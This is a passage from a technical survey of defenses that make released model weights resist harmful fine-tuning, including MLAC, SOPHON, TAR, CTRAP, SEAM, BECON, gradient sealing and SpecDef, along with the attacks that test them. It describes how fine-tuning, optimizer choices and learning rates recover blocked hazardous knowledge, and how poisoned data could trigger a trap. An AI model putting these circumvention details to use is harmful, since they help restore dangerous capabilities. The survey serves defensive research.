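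$$L_S - \min(\beta,\; \alpha \cdot L_A \cdot L_{\text{dis}}).$$

$L_S$ and $L_A$ are the classification errors on the source and auxiliary domains, and $L_{\text{dis}}$ is the distance between the network's representations of the two. Training lowers $L_S$ and raises $L_A$ and $L_{\text{dis}}$, while the scale $\alpha$ and the cap $\beta$ keep the second term from dominating. Wang, Xu and colleagues added the distance because raising $L_A$ alone might change only the final layers, which somebody could retrain with a few labeled examples.

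The added distance didn't help much. Deng and colleagues took a classifier trained on ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten easily distinguished classes, and used non-transferable learning to block CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten other classes. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 started at 10.3 percent, about the level of guessing. After 20 passes through the attacker's training data, it was 84.4 percent, compared with 84.8 percent for an unprotected model.

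Retraining only the final layer worked better on the protected model than on the original, reaching 56.2 percent instead of 44.5. The protected model's features therefore still carried plenty of information about the blocked pictures, possibly because the protection had involved training on those pictures and their labels. In their survey *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025) say that researchers often overlook this kind of robustness.

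### The two-level loop

A method meant to withstand fine-tuning has to take fine-tuning into account. Suppose two versions of a model both have an error of 5 on the blocked task, but after 50 steps of fine-tuning, the error is 1 for one version and 4.8 for the other. The second version is safer because it still performs poorly on the blocked task, but a method that measures error only before fine-tuning would score the two versions the same.

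The solution comes from meta-learning, where researchers usually look for starting weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly. Here the developer looks for weights from which it learns one task badly:

1. Copy the current weights.
2. In the inner loop, fine-tune the copy on the blocked task for $K$ steps, as an attacker would.
3. Along the way, measure how well the copy does on blocked examples that it hasn't trained on.
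4. In the outer loop, change the original weights so that the next copy will do worse. In the same update or the next one, train them on permitted material to protect ordinary performance.
5. Discard the copy and repeat with different attack settings.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, write the objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}\sim\mathcal{A}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] \;+\; \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

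Here $\theta$ is the weights that the developer will release, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of simulated attacks, which differ in their data and settings. An attack on a copy of the model produces the weights $\text{attack}(\theta)$. The tamper-resistance loss $L_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the attacked copy does badly on the blocked task, and $L_{\text{retain}}$ is low when the released model does well on permitted material. The two $\lambda$ values set the balance between these losses.

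The outer loop is hard to compute because the developer changes $\theta$ but measures the result at the copy. If the attack is a single step with learning rate $\eta$ on the attacker's loss $\ell$, the copy has weights $\theta' = \theta - \eta\nabla\ell(\theta)$, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{TR}}(\theta') = (I - \eta H)\,\nabla L_{\text{TR}}(\theta'),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\ell$. For a model with 8 billion weights, $H$ would have 64 quintillion entries. Software can work with $H$ without writing it out, but this is still expensive, and longer attacks add a factor for every step. Deng and colleagues and Tamirisa and colleagues therefore leave $H$ out. They compute the gradient at the copy and apply it to the original weights as though the two were in the same place, which is cheaper but less accurate.

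### Meta-learned adversarial censoring

Henderson and colleagues introduced this approach in 2022 with meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC). They tried to keep BERT-tiny, a very small language model, from learning to guess a person's gender from a biography while preserving its ability to classify the person's profession. The outer loop minimized the error on professions minus the average error of the attacked copies on gender.

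MLAC also strengthens the simulated attacker by tuning its learning rate and final layer during training to help the attack succeed. When a task has only two answers, a model that always names the wrong gender has a very high error, but anyone can recover the right answers by reversing its outputs. MLAC therefore fits the best linear correction to the copy's outputs before measuring the error, so reversed answers no longer count as a failed attack.

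The attacker tried 50 combinations of settings and kept the best. The protected model learned to guess gender no better than a network with random weights, whatever the size of the attacker's dataset. Sixteen inner-loop steps were enough, although the real attacks ran for up to 1,000 steps. An older method, which removes information about gender from the features without simulating fine-tuning, had no apparent effect once the attacker fine-tuned the model. This is good evidence that the simulated fine-tuning was responsible for the protection.

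Henderson and colleagues fine-tuned the protected model on only one permitted task, classifying professions. It learned from a few examples better than the original BERT-tiny did. They point out that this comparison favors MLAC, because the protection had included training on professions. The experiment shows that a model can be hard to tune for one task and easy to tune for another that the developer picked in advance, but most users of an open model will have tasks that the developer didn't pick.

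### SOPHON

SOPHON, by Deng and colleagues, extended the loop to larger models that classify or generate images. It alternates between two phases. The first fine-tunes copies of the model for 50 steps and changes the model's weights to make the copies fail. The second trains the model on its original task. The simulated attacks use a range of batch sizes and learning rates from one millionth to one hundredth.

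Training the model to increase the usual error measure was unstable. That measure is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability a classifier assigns to the right answer. Its gradient grows as the answers get worse, so training to increase it tends to diverge. Deng and colleagues instead minimize $-\log(1-p)$, whose gradient shrinks as $p$ approaches zero.

SOPHON also has a version that needs no labels, which pushes the classifier toward equal probabilities for all classes. A developer using the version with labels could block a model from guessing race from photographs of faces and still allow other tasks on the same photographs. The version without labels suppresses every classification task on them, including those of legitimate users.

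The main experiment used the same data as the test of non-transferable learning:

| Model | Original task (ImageNette) | Blocked task (CIFAR-10) after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 | n/a | 62.7% |
| Unprotected | 99.6% | 84.8% |
| Non-transferable learning | 90.2% | 84.4% |
| SOPHON | 96.2% | 15.2% |

SOPHON lowered accuracy on the original task by 3.4 points, and the attacker would have done far better by training a model from scratch. Deng and colleagues tried seven restricted domains, five for classification and two for generating faces, and no blocked classifier exceeded 20 percent accuracy under the standard attack. They also tried six architectures. Accuracy on the original task ranged from 96.2 percent for the largest classifier, with 54 million weights, to 91.2 percent for the smallest, with about 10 million. Deng and colleagues suggest that a larger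 network has more capacity to meet both goals, though the smaller networks may also have been less accurate before SOPHON was applied.

The image generator's error on the original pictures rose from 0.478 to 0.500. After fine-tuning on faces, its error on faces was 0.705, compared with 0.479 for a generator trained from scratch.

The standard attack used one optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. With two other common optimizers and longer training, the attacker reached 76 to 79 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. This was better than starting from scratch but took about ten times as many passes through the data.

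Deng and colleagues did not evaluate fine-tuning on permitted tasks, so their results can't rule out that SOPHON made the model hard to fine-tune for every task.

### TAR

Tamirisa and colleagues applied the loop to a much larger language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). TAR starts with a fairly ordinary unlearning step, which pushes the representation of each token in hazardous text toward a random vector assigned to that token. It then trains the model for 750 rounds against simulated attacks of up to 64 steps. To save computation, it treats several points along one attack as separate attacks of different lengths.

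They found that the choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ made a large difference. When they tried to raise the attacker's error, as MLAC does, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of the simulated attack and then quickly fell. So they instead raised the entropy of the attacked copy's predictions, which means training the model so that the copy spreads probability as evenly as possible over the possible next tokens.

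The protection lasted well beyond the 64 fine-tuning steps simulated during training. In one attack, which used 1,000 steps of fine-tuning to try to restore biology knowledge, the model's error never fell below 7. Assigning equal probability to every token in the vocabulary would give an error of 11.8. When the model had instead been trained with an ordinary unlearning method, the same attack restored the knowledge in fewer than 20 steps.

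The table gives the results on WMDP, averaged over 26 attacks for biology and 24 for each of the other subjects. Each attack lasted 500 steps. General accuracy is the MMLU score, excluding subjects related to the blocked one.

| Blocked subject | General accuracy, original | General accuracy, TAR | WMDP, original | WMDP after attack, RMU | WMDP after attack, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 67.3% | 54.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% |
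| Chemistry | 68.2% | 56.5% | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2% | 60.7% | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% |

TAR resisted these attacks far better than RMU, but it lowered general accuracy by an average of 10.6 points. That accuracy score excludes the subjects closest to the blocked one, so it doesn't reflect any additional loss in, say, college biology.

The averages also somewhat overstate TAR's safety, since an attacker can try 26 attacks and keep the best result. TAR was less reliable against attacks that used LoRA adapters or certain learning rates. Its resistance also depended on which attacks the developer had simulated during training. For example, some attacks fine-tune the model on harmless text in one phase and hazardous text in another. Adding attacks of this type to the training lowered the model's biology accuracy after such attacks from 58.7 to 29.7 percent.

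Tamirisa and colleagues also tested the two stages of TAR separately on biology. The initial unlearning stage alone lowered general accuracy to 59.7 percent and gave little protection against fine-tuning. Rehearsal alone left general accuracy at 62.5 percent and resisted attacks almost as well as full TAR, but the released model scored 47.3 percent on the WMDP questions before any attack, so an attacker could have used it without fine-tuning. TAR therefore needs both stages.

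Lowering $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ from 4 to 1 restored nearly 8 points of general accuracy and raised the WMDP score after the attacks by less than 5 points. A developer might well prefer the lower value.

TAR did less to protect a model's refusals of harmful requests. After both models were fine-tuned on harmful conversations, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9 percent of the time with the TAR model and 72.5 percent with the ordinary model. Before fine-tuning, they succeeded more often with the TAR model (31.4 percent) than with the ordinary one (14.7 percent), and the TAR model scored lower on a test of conversational ability (6.3 out of 10, compared with 8.1).

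The same paper adapted the two older methods to Llama for comparison. On biology, the MLAC version kept 49.1 percent general accuracy but reached 50.6 percent on WMDP after the attacks. The SOPHON version's general accuracy was 27.2 percent, close to guessing. The makers of a competing method ran this comparison, though they report tuning both versions heavily.

Unlike Deng and colleagues, Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned their protected models on a permitted subject that they hadn't singled out for protection. After training on economics texts, the biology-protected model's score on economics questions rose from 59.7 to 64.7 percent, while its WMDP biology score rose only from 28.1 to 30.1. This is encouraging, but they didn't report how much an unprotected model would have gained from the same training. They also used a learning rate ten to twenty times lower than in most of their attacks,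 and economics is very different from biology.

### Making the whole model collapse

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *CTRAP* that removing selected knowledge is the wrong approach because the underlying problem is a model's general adaptability. A model that understands language, reasons and learns quickly from examples can use those abilities to relearn harmful behavior. In their experiment, two unlearning methods slowed harmful fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B at first, but after about 400 steps the models' errors on harmful data were close to an undefended model's.

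That result fits their explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that unlearning hid the harmful behavior and fine-tuning uncovered it. Deeb and Roger found this for facts from pretraining. Yi and colleagues didn't test the two explanations against each other. Their remedy could work whichever is right, because it aims to leave the attacker with a model that can't do anything.

CTRAP, short for Collapse Trap, prepares a model to lose its general ability if someone fine-tunes it on harmful data. It defines collapse as predicting one fixed token $e$ whatever the text:

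$$\ell_{\text{collapse}}(\theta) = \text{average of } -\log p_\theta(e \mid \text{preceding text}).$$

This loss is low when the model has collapsed. The developer then trains the model to minimize

$$\ell(\theta;\, D_{\text{alignment}}) + \lambda\, \ell_{\text{collapse}}\big(\theta - \alpha\nabla\ell(\theta;\, D_{\text{harmful}});\, D_{\text{general}}\big).$$

The first term trains ordinary safe and helpful behavior. The second simulates one fine-tuning step of size $\alpha$ on harmful data and rewards collapse on general conversation afterward. CTRAP therefore uses the two-level loop with a single inner step, but it is designed to make the attacked copy bad at everything, unlike TAR, which is designed to keep it bad at the blocked task. After harmful fine-tuning, the protected model answered a question about making LSD with a few sensible words followed by "error" over and over.

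After fine-tuning on 500 harmful examples, Google's Gemma2-9B gave harmful responses 65.5 percent of the time without protection and 11.3 percent with CTRAP. Llama-2-7B did worse with CTRAP, going from 12.8 percent after 400 examples to 30.7 percent after 500, so a larger dataset might have overcome the trap. The attackers in this study also upload their data to a company that does the fine-tuning, so they can't choose the settings as they could with an open-weight model. Training with CTRAP took 2.8 times as long as ordinary safety training, though the developer only has to do it once.

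Yi and colleagues tested permitted fine-tuning on three tasks and averaged the results over three models. With CTRAP, accuracy was 93.7 percent on judging the sentiment of film reviews (93.0 without it), 84.9 percent on sorting news stories (85.6) and 40.7 percent on grade-school math (40.7). CTRAP changed accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points, but none of the tasks resembles the harmful data.

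Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, set a similar trap without simulating a step. Their method, SEAM, looks at two gradients, $g_a$ from harmful data and $g_b$ from ordinary harmless data. After a small harmful step of size $\eta$, the error on harmless data becomes approximately

$$L_b(\theta - \eta g_a) \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta\, g_a\cdot g_b .$$

If the two gradients point in opposite directions, their dot product is negative and a training step on harmful data raises the error on harmless data. SEAM trains the model toward that condition. It also trains the model to refuse harmful requests and to do badly on harmful answers, so that the attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model along the way.

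On Llama-2-7B, SEAM lowered the average score on four general tests from 51.6 to only 50.8 percent, and fine-tuning on four permitted tasks worked about as well as before. Strong attacks brought the general score below 30 percent. Wang, Zhu and Wang count an attack as successful if harmfulness exceeds 10 percent while the general score stays above 30. By that standard, one of their weaker attacks succeeded when it used kinds of harm that SEAM hadn't trained on, with harmfulness at 11.7 percent and a general score of 49.7. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tests both SEAM and TAR and concludes that both are susceptible to simple attacks.

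### Legitimate users whose data resembles the trigger

A content moderator who trains a model to recognize hate speech, or a security firm that trains one on descriptions of malware, may produce updates much like an attacker's.

SEAM's formula can help estimate how similar a user's data can be to harmful data before training on it damages the model. In an invented example with two weights, let the harmful gradient be $(1, 0)$ and the general gradient $(-0.6, 0.8)$. Their dot product is $-0.6$, so harmful training damages the model. A user whose gradient is $(0.6, 0.8)$ gets a dot product of $0.28$, and the model's general ability improves slightly. Another user's data may contain nothing harmful, but if its gradient is closer to the harmful one, at $(0.96, 0.28)$, the dot product is $-0.35$ and the model suffers more than half the damage meant for the attacker.

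The most direct test so far is reassuring. Wang, Zhu and Wang fine-tuned the SEAM model on 2,000 harmless prompts that sound sensitive, with answers written by GPT-5-mini. The model's general score rose from 50.8 to 52.4 percent, and it refused fewer safe requests. However, they used LoRA, which they class among the weaker attacks, where even harmful data tends not to trigger the collapse. The answers were also safe, whereas a moderator's dataset would contain actual abuse. Full fine-tuning on such a dataset would be a harder test.

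A trap might also be set off by accident, because large datasets often contain a few harmful examples that nobody noticed. Yi and colleagues report that mixtures of harmless and harmful data also trigger CTRAP's collapse, but more gradually. SEAM seems more tolerant. When a fifth of the training data was harmful, its general score was 50.8 percent, almost exactly what it had been before. If small amounts of harmful data do set off a trap, someone could sabotage other people's models by adding harmful examples to a popular public dataset.

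The evidence for TAR is less favorable, and it comes from the tests of its resistance. Tamirisa and colleagues represented hazardous biology with a general biology dataset and text that another language model had labeled as cell biology. For cybersecurity, they used about 18,000 published solutions to hacking competitions, which students read to learn the subject. Twenty of the 26 biology attacks fine-tuned the model only on the cell-biology text, which a university could also do to build a cell-biology tutor.

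Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that when TAR keeps hazardous knowledge low after an attack, the model's general accuracy is also low. They consider this acceptable when the user is an attacker, but warn that legitimate users would have to keep anything resembling the forget set out of their data. The university couldn't do that without giving up the tutor. It could start again from the original weights, but it would have lost what it spent on the training and might not know why the training had failed.

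## Changing features and weights so that learning is slow

Simulating attacks during training takes a lot of computing time, and the protection depends on which attacks the developer simulated. Some researchers instead try to make fine-tuning on the blocked task slow. Nearly all fine-tuning uses gradient descent, which moves the weights a little at a time in whatever direction lowers the loss. Its speed depends on the shape of the loss around the current weights. If that shape is unfavorable enough for the blocked task, an attacker should need far more steps to teach the model the task.

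### The condition number

A loss can be steep in one direction and nearly flat in another, like a valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. The learning rate sets the length of each step. An attacker has to keep it low enough to avoid leaping back and forth between the sides, which makes progress along the floor slow. The condition number measures how uneven the valley is:

$$\kappa = \frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sigma_{\min}},$$

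where $\sigma_{\max}$ and $\sigma_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest curvatures of the loss.

The effect is easiest to see when the loss is a simple bowl. Let $e_i$ be the remaining error in a direction with curvature $\sigma_i$. One step with learning rate $\eta$ changes it to

$$(1-\eta\,\sigma_i)\,e_i .$$

If $\eta$ is above $2/\sigma_{\max}$, the error in the steepest direction grows at every step and training diverges. The standard choice, $\eta = 1/\sigma_{\max}$, removes the steepest error in a single step. In the slowest direction, it leaves a fraction $1 - 1/\kappa$ of the error each time. Cutting that error to 1 percent takes this many steps:

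| Condition number | Error left after each step | Steps to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 44 |
| 100 | 99% | 459 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 4,603 |

For large condition numbers, the number of steps is about 4.6 times $\kappa$.

A developer can raise the condition number without removing any information. Suppose a classifier reads two unrelated features of equal size, so that $\kappa = 1$ and one step is enough. The developer then divides the second feature by 10. The classifier can compensate with a weight ten times as large, so its best possible accuracy stays the same. But curvature depends on the square of a feature's size, so it falls to a hundredth in that direction, and $\kappa$ rises to 100. The attacker now needs 459 steps to learn what used to take one.

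This kind of protection could make it slower both to relearn old knowledge and to learn new knowledge. Its effectiveness also depends heavily on how the attacker trains, since an attacker could undo it by multiplying the second feature by 10.

### Immunization by condition number

Under the definition of immunization by Zheng and colleagues, introduced earlier, the features should make this number much larger for the harmful task without raising it for the permitted task or hurting performance there. When the features are a reversible linear transformation, the best performance a classifier can reach on the permitted task doesn't change, for the reason given in the example with two features.

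To find such features, they add two terms to the ordinary training loss. With $\overline{\sigma^2}$ for the average of the squared curvatures, the terms are

$$R_{\text{well}} = \tfrac12\big(\sigma_{\max}^2 - \overline{\sigma^2}\big), \qquad R_{\text{ill}} = \frac{1}{\tfrac12\big(\overline{\sigma^2} - \sigma_{\min}^2\big)} .$$

Minimizing $R_{\text{well}}$ on the permitted task pulls the largest curvature down toward the average, and minimizing $R_{\text{ill}}$ on the harmful task pushes the smallest curvature away from the average. Zheng and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every sufficiently small step on $R_{\text{well}}$ alone lowers the condition number, and every such step on $R_{\text{ill}}$ alone raises it. They have no such guarantee when the two terms are combined with ordinary training, and in practice the developer has to balance them by hand.

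The simplest test used records of house sales with 79 inputs. The permitted task was predicting lot size, and the "harmful" task was predicting sale price. Immunization raised the harmful task's condition number by a factor of about 19 and lowered the permitted task's by about the same factor. Using only the term that worsens the harmful task raised its condition number 90-fold, but also raised the permitted task's 72-fold. This is the main argument for including both terms.

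Zheng and colleagues summarize each result by dividing the change on the harmful task by the change on the permitted one, which gives 356 for house prices. That figure overstates the protection, because only the 19-fold increase on the harmful task affects the attacker. The other factor of 19 comes from making the permitted task easier, which is welcome but doesn't help stop an attack.

They also tried handwritten digits, with recognizing one digit as the permitted task and recognizing another as the harmful one. The method worked on all 90 pairs, raising the condition number of the harmful task about sixfold on average. For deeper networks, they changed only the last layers of two image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The blocked tasks were recognizing car models and the country where a photograph was taken.

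| Classifier | Blocked task | Harmful condition number | ImageNet accuracy before | ImageNet accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Cars | 2.4 times larger | 68.2% | 62.4% |
| ResNet18 | Countries | 3.3 times larger | 68.2% | 65.0% |
| ViT | Cars | 7.9 times larger | 81.8% | 82.8% |
| ViT | Countries | 20.9 times larger | 81.8% | 83.2% |

The theory doesn't cover these networks, so it is encouraging that the method had any effect. ResNet18 lost up to six points of accuracy for a modest gain in resistance, while ViT gained resistance without losing accuracy. The only permitted task was ImageNet, which the classifiers had already learned, so the experiment doesn't show whether a user could still adapt the classifiers to something new, such as identifying birds.

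The larger problem is that this definition covers only an attacker who freezes the features and trains a new final layer by gradient descent. In the house-price example, an attacker could instead find the best weights in one calculation with the textbook formula for linear regression. With a deep network, an attacker could also train the layers that the developer changed.

### Making the slope small as well

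Nguyen and colleagues raise a different objection, which applies even if the attacker uses plain gradient descent. A large condition number makes the slowest direction slow, but the attacker may not need that direction. In an invented example with curvatures of 100 and 1 and an error of 1 in each direction, the loss is

$$\tfrac12(100 \times 1^2 + 1 \times 1^2) = 50.5 .$$

One standard step removes the steep error and reduces the other to 0.99, so the loss falls to $\tfrac12 \times 0.99^2 = 0.49$. The attacker eliminates 99 percent of the loss in one step, although $\kappa$ is 100 and the error in the slow direction has hardly changed.

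Nguyen and colleagues therefore derived a lower limit on the loss that remains after fine-tuning. For small learning rates, and slightly simplified, it is

$$\text{remaining loss after } t \text{ steps} \;\ge\; \Big(1-\frac1\kappa\Big)^{t} \times \text{initial loss} \;-\; \frac{\eta}{2}\, G,$$

where both losses are measured from the lowest possible value and $G$ adds up the squared slopes that the attacker meets along the way. To keep the loss high, the developer needs a large condition number and also small slopes. In the valley picture, the released model should sit on a plateau, where the harmful loss is high but no direction leads down quickly.

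BECON, the method they published in November 2026, trains a language model to minimize

$$L_{\text{align}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{plateau}} + \lambda_2 \min_k \lVert g_k\rVert^2 - \lambda_3 \max_k \lVert g_k \rVert^2 .$$

$L_{\text{align}}$ is the ordinary training loss on safe answers to harmful requests. To compute $L_{\text{plateau}}$, BECON takes one short step in the direction an attacker would take and measures how far the harmful loss falls. For a step of length $\rho$, the fall is roughly $\rho$ times the slope, so penalizing the fall reduces the slope. BECON gives more weight to the harmful examples whose loss changes most.

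The last two terms are meant to increase the condition number. Nobody can compute all the curvatures of a model with billions of weights, so BECON splits the harmful examples into small groups and computes the gradient $g_k$ for each one. The squared length of each gradient is a rough substitute for curvature that takes little compute. BECON shrinks the smallest gradients and enlarges the largest. Enlarging a gradient partly conflicts with flattening the loss surface, so the result depends on how the developer sets the term weights $\lambda$.

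An experiment with Llama-2-7B suggests that the plateau provides most of the protection. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 200 harmful examples and 800 grade-school math problems. Afterward, a model with ordinary safety training gave harmful responses to 23.9 percent of malicious prompts. Adding only the condition-number terms lowered this to 20.1 percent, adding only the plateau term lowered it to 10.4 percent, and adding both lowered it to 3.7 percent.

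They also tested relearning on the WMDP biology questions with two versions of Zephyr-7B, one that had unlearned the material with NPO alone and one that had unlearned it with NPO and BECON together. Both started at about 26 percent accuracy, close to guessing.

| Attack | NPO | NPO with BECON |
|---|---|---|
| Three passes through the relearning data | 51% | 26% |
| 60 relearning examples | 63% | 36% |

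After 60 examples, the NPO model scored almost as high as Zephyr-7B had before any unlearning, roughly 65 percent. BECON made a large difference, but these attacks were small. The model with BECON had already gained ten points from 60 examples, and an attacker who has 60 can probably find more.

Longer attacks were more successful in a separate test, where the attacker fine-tuned Llama-2-7B only on harmful conversations. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses. It includes TAR and representation noising (RepNoise), a 2024 method by Rosati and other researchers that combines unlearning with noise to erase harmful knowledge or hinder training on it.

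| Passes through the harmful data | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6% | 13.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 50.6% | 16.3% | 3.4% |
| 20 | 54.5% | 15.7% | 27.5% |
| 50 | 55.1% | 43.4% | 50.2% |
| 100 | 54.9% | 55.8% | 52.5% |

BECON was the best of the three against short attacks and RepNoise was better against medium-length ones, but after 100 passes they performed about the same. The learning rate mattered as much as the length of the attack. Raising it from 0.00001 to 0.00005 increased BECON's share of harmful responses from 1.0 to 34.3 percent. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it, which is what their formula predicts, since more steps and a higher learning rate both lower the limit.

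The formula also assumes a bowl-shaped loss and plain gradient descent on the whole dataset. The attacks used AdamW, a common optimizer that divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. AdamW can therefore keep changing the weights fairly quickly where the slope is small, so a plateau should slow it less than the theory suggests.

BECON had moderate drawbacks for ordinary users. It lowered accuracy by half a point on MMLU and from 76.3 to 71.7 percent on ARC, a test of school science. After harmless fine-tuning, the protected model did better than the original at sorting news stories (88.5 percent compared with 84.1) and worse at grade-school math (16.0 compared with 18.2).

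### Gradient sealing

A plateau makes the whole gradient small for harmful data. Li, Wang and colleagues try to shrink it only in the parts of the network that an attacker is likely to use. Their method, Gradient-Sealed Unlearning, dates from September 2026 and starts from a result about a single fine-tuning step. Let $S$ be the model's score in the forbidden domain, $g$ the attacker's gradient and $\eta$ the learning rate. Their Proposition 3.1 states that

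$$\text{increase in } S \;\le\; \eta\, C\, \lVert \Pi g \rVert + \text{terms of order } \eta^2 .$$

$\Pi$ keeps only the part of the gradient along weight directions that affect the forbidden score, and $C$ limits how quickly the score can change as the weights move. The model's current score doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so unlearning can bring the score to zero and still leave the model able to relearn quickly.

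Li, Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network. On a forbidden question, its output is $w \times u$, where $u$ is the activation of one neuron and $w$ is the weight on its output. The right answer is 1. Two models have $w = 0$, so both output zero and look equally safe, but $u$ is 1 in one model and 0.1 in the other. The attacker's gradient for $w$ is $-u$, so one step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $w$ to $\eta u$ and the output to $\eta u^2$. With the same learning rate, the output moves 100 times less in the model with the weaker activation.

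However, the limit is proportional to the learning rate, which the attacker chooses. If the developer makes the relevant gradient ten times smaller, the attacker can restore the original limit by making the learning rate ten times larger, as long as training remains stable.

The developer doesn't have the attacker's data, so the method uses a stand-in, a proxy set of forbidden examples:

1. Fine-tune a disposable copy of the model on the proxy set for a short time. Li, Wang and colleagues call this a look-ahead.
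2. Compare the copy with the original on the same text, and find the gates whose inputs rose most. A gate is a unit inside an MLP that controls how much of a signal passes through.
3. Discard the copy. Train the original model to push the inputs of those gates far below zero, while also suppressing forbidden answers and preserving ordinary performance.

The third step relies on the gates' activation function, called SiLU. The gradient that reaches a gate's weights is proportional to the slope of this function, which is 0.5 at an input of zero, about 0.05 in size at an input of −4, and about 0.001 at −9. A gate deep in negative territory passes on almost no signal, so fine-tuning hardly changes its weights. The sealing loss is

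$$L_{\text{seal}} = \text{average of } \max(0,\; u - \tau)^2,$$

where $u$ is now the input to a selected gate and $\tau$ is a threshold such as −4. Pushing down the inputs needs only ordinary gradients. Penalizing the attacker's gradient directly would require second derivatives, which cost much more to compute.

The look-ahead predicts where learning will happen. In Qwen3.5-2B, Li, Wang and colleagues ranked the channels in each layer twice, by how much they changed during the look-ahead and during a later attack with different facts. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.62. But when the researchers blocked updates to the top 10 percent of channels during an attack, the attacker's gain fell by only 24 percent, though this was better than blocking random channels. Developers also can't block an attacker's updates after they release a model.

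The released model's gates were far from fully closed. Sealing reduced the average slope by about 24 percent on forbidden text and by 11 percent on text the model was still supposed to handle. Only around 3 or 4 percent of gate inputs on forbidden text fell below −4, compared with 0.4 percent before sealing. Ten passes of the fine-tuning attack then raised the average slope from 0.31 to 0.37, undoing most of the drop from the original 0.40.

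The main test measured how well six models could learn facts about invented authors absent from their training data. The defender and the attacker had different facts about the same authors. The score is extraction strength, the share of each answer, counting back from its end, that the model predicts without a mistake. The table gives the score after five passes of the attack, then the highest score during ten passes while the model still had at least 90 percent of its general ability.

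| Model | After five passes, unprotected | After five passes, sealed | Highest while usable, unprotected | Highest while usable, sealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.3% | 12.4% | 50.1% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.4% | 19.9% | 50.8% | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 18.0% | 53.7% | 86.2% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 6.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 26.4% | 21.8% | 66.1% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 90.9% | 92.9% | 98.5% | 98.4% |

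After five passes, sealing had lowered extraction by less than five points at best. It made no useful difference on Qwen3.5-9B, which learned nearly everything. The last two columns vary widely, probably because a small change in general ability decides whether a late stage of the attack counts. Sealing Llama-3.1-8B left the attacker with a more capable usable model than not sealing it did. Li, Wang and colleagues correctly emphasize that their method ranked first or second among the defenses in most comparisons, but the other defenses also did little on this test.

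Most of the protection against relearning the WMDP biology material, described earlier, came from something that ordinary unlearning also provides. The protection looks much stronger in this test, but RMU, which has no sealing, did almost as well under the same attack. After 125 updates, RMU's accuracy was 34.8 percent, compared with 34.1 percent for the sealed model.

In a more detailed experiment on Qwen3.5-2B, sealing itself helped reduce extraction. Average extraction over the first five passes was 4.2 percent with the full method, 5.0 percent without the sealing loss, and 5.2 percent when the method sealed random gates. After ten passes, the benefit of sealing had shrunk from 0.8 to 0.4 points.

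In the same experiment, the sealed model didn't learn more slowly. Its extraction rose by 2.0 points over ten passes, from 3.4 to 5.4 percent, while the unprotected model's rose by 0.9 points, from 6.0 to 6.9. The sealed model finished lower because it started lower. Li, Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only lower extraction within the attack they ran. The attack was also very weak, since even the unprotected model learned almost nothing from it.

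A user might fine-tune a protected model for a harmless purpose and republish it, and an attacker might then start from that version. The next experiment therefore tested whether harmless fine-tuning would undo the protection. After two passes through economics texts and ten passes of the attack, extraction was 5.06 percent for the sealed model and 6.50 percent for the unprotected one. The sealed model kept its advantage, but the margin was modest and came from a single run.

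### Inflating the weights

In February 2026, Rosati and colleagues took slow learning to an extreme. They consider three ways to slow fine-tuning. A developer could trap the model in a bad region of weights, but such traps are rare in large networks and hard to find. The developer could move the weights far from any that do well on the harmful task, but a pretrained model starts close to good solutions for most tasks. The remaining option is to increase the curvature of the loss. If the largest curvature is high enough, any ordinary learning rate makes training diverge, and a rate low enough to be stable barely changes the model.

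Their method, SpecDef (short for Spectral Deformation), uses the singular values of the weight matrices, which measure how much a matrix stretches its input in each of its main directions. Rosati and colleagues prove that the largest curvature of the loss is at least as large as a quantity proportional to the largest singular value of a weight matrix. SpecDef multiplies the 25 largest singular values of a few matrices by a factor $\alpha$, often 10,000 or more. It then inserts an extra layer after each matrix to shrink the result back:

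$$W = C\,W', \qquad W' = U\tilde\Sigma V^\top, \qquad C = U\,\Sigma\,\tilde\Sigma^{-1}U^\top .$$

Here $W = U\Sigma V^\top$ is the original matrix, $\tilde\Sigma$ contains the inflated singular values, and $C$ is the extra layer. The product is exactly the original matrix, so the model gives the same answers as before.

Suppose a model has a single weight that multiplies its input by 2, and it should learn to multiply by 3. SpecDef replaces that weight with two factors, 20,000 followed by 0.0001, which still multiply the input by 2. With an input of 1 and a learning rate of 0.00001, one training step changes the original model's output from 2 to 2.00001. In the altered model, the gradient for the small factor is 20,000 times as large, so one step raises that factor from 0.0001 to about 0.2 and the output jumps to about 4,000. To keep training stable, the learning rate would have to be about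 2,000 times lower. In a larger network, all the other weights would hardly move at that rate, and the computer might round many of their updates to zero.

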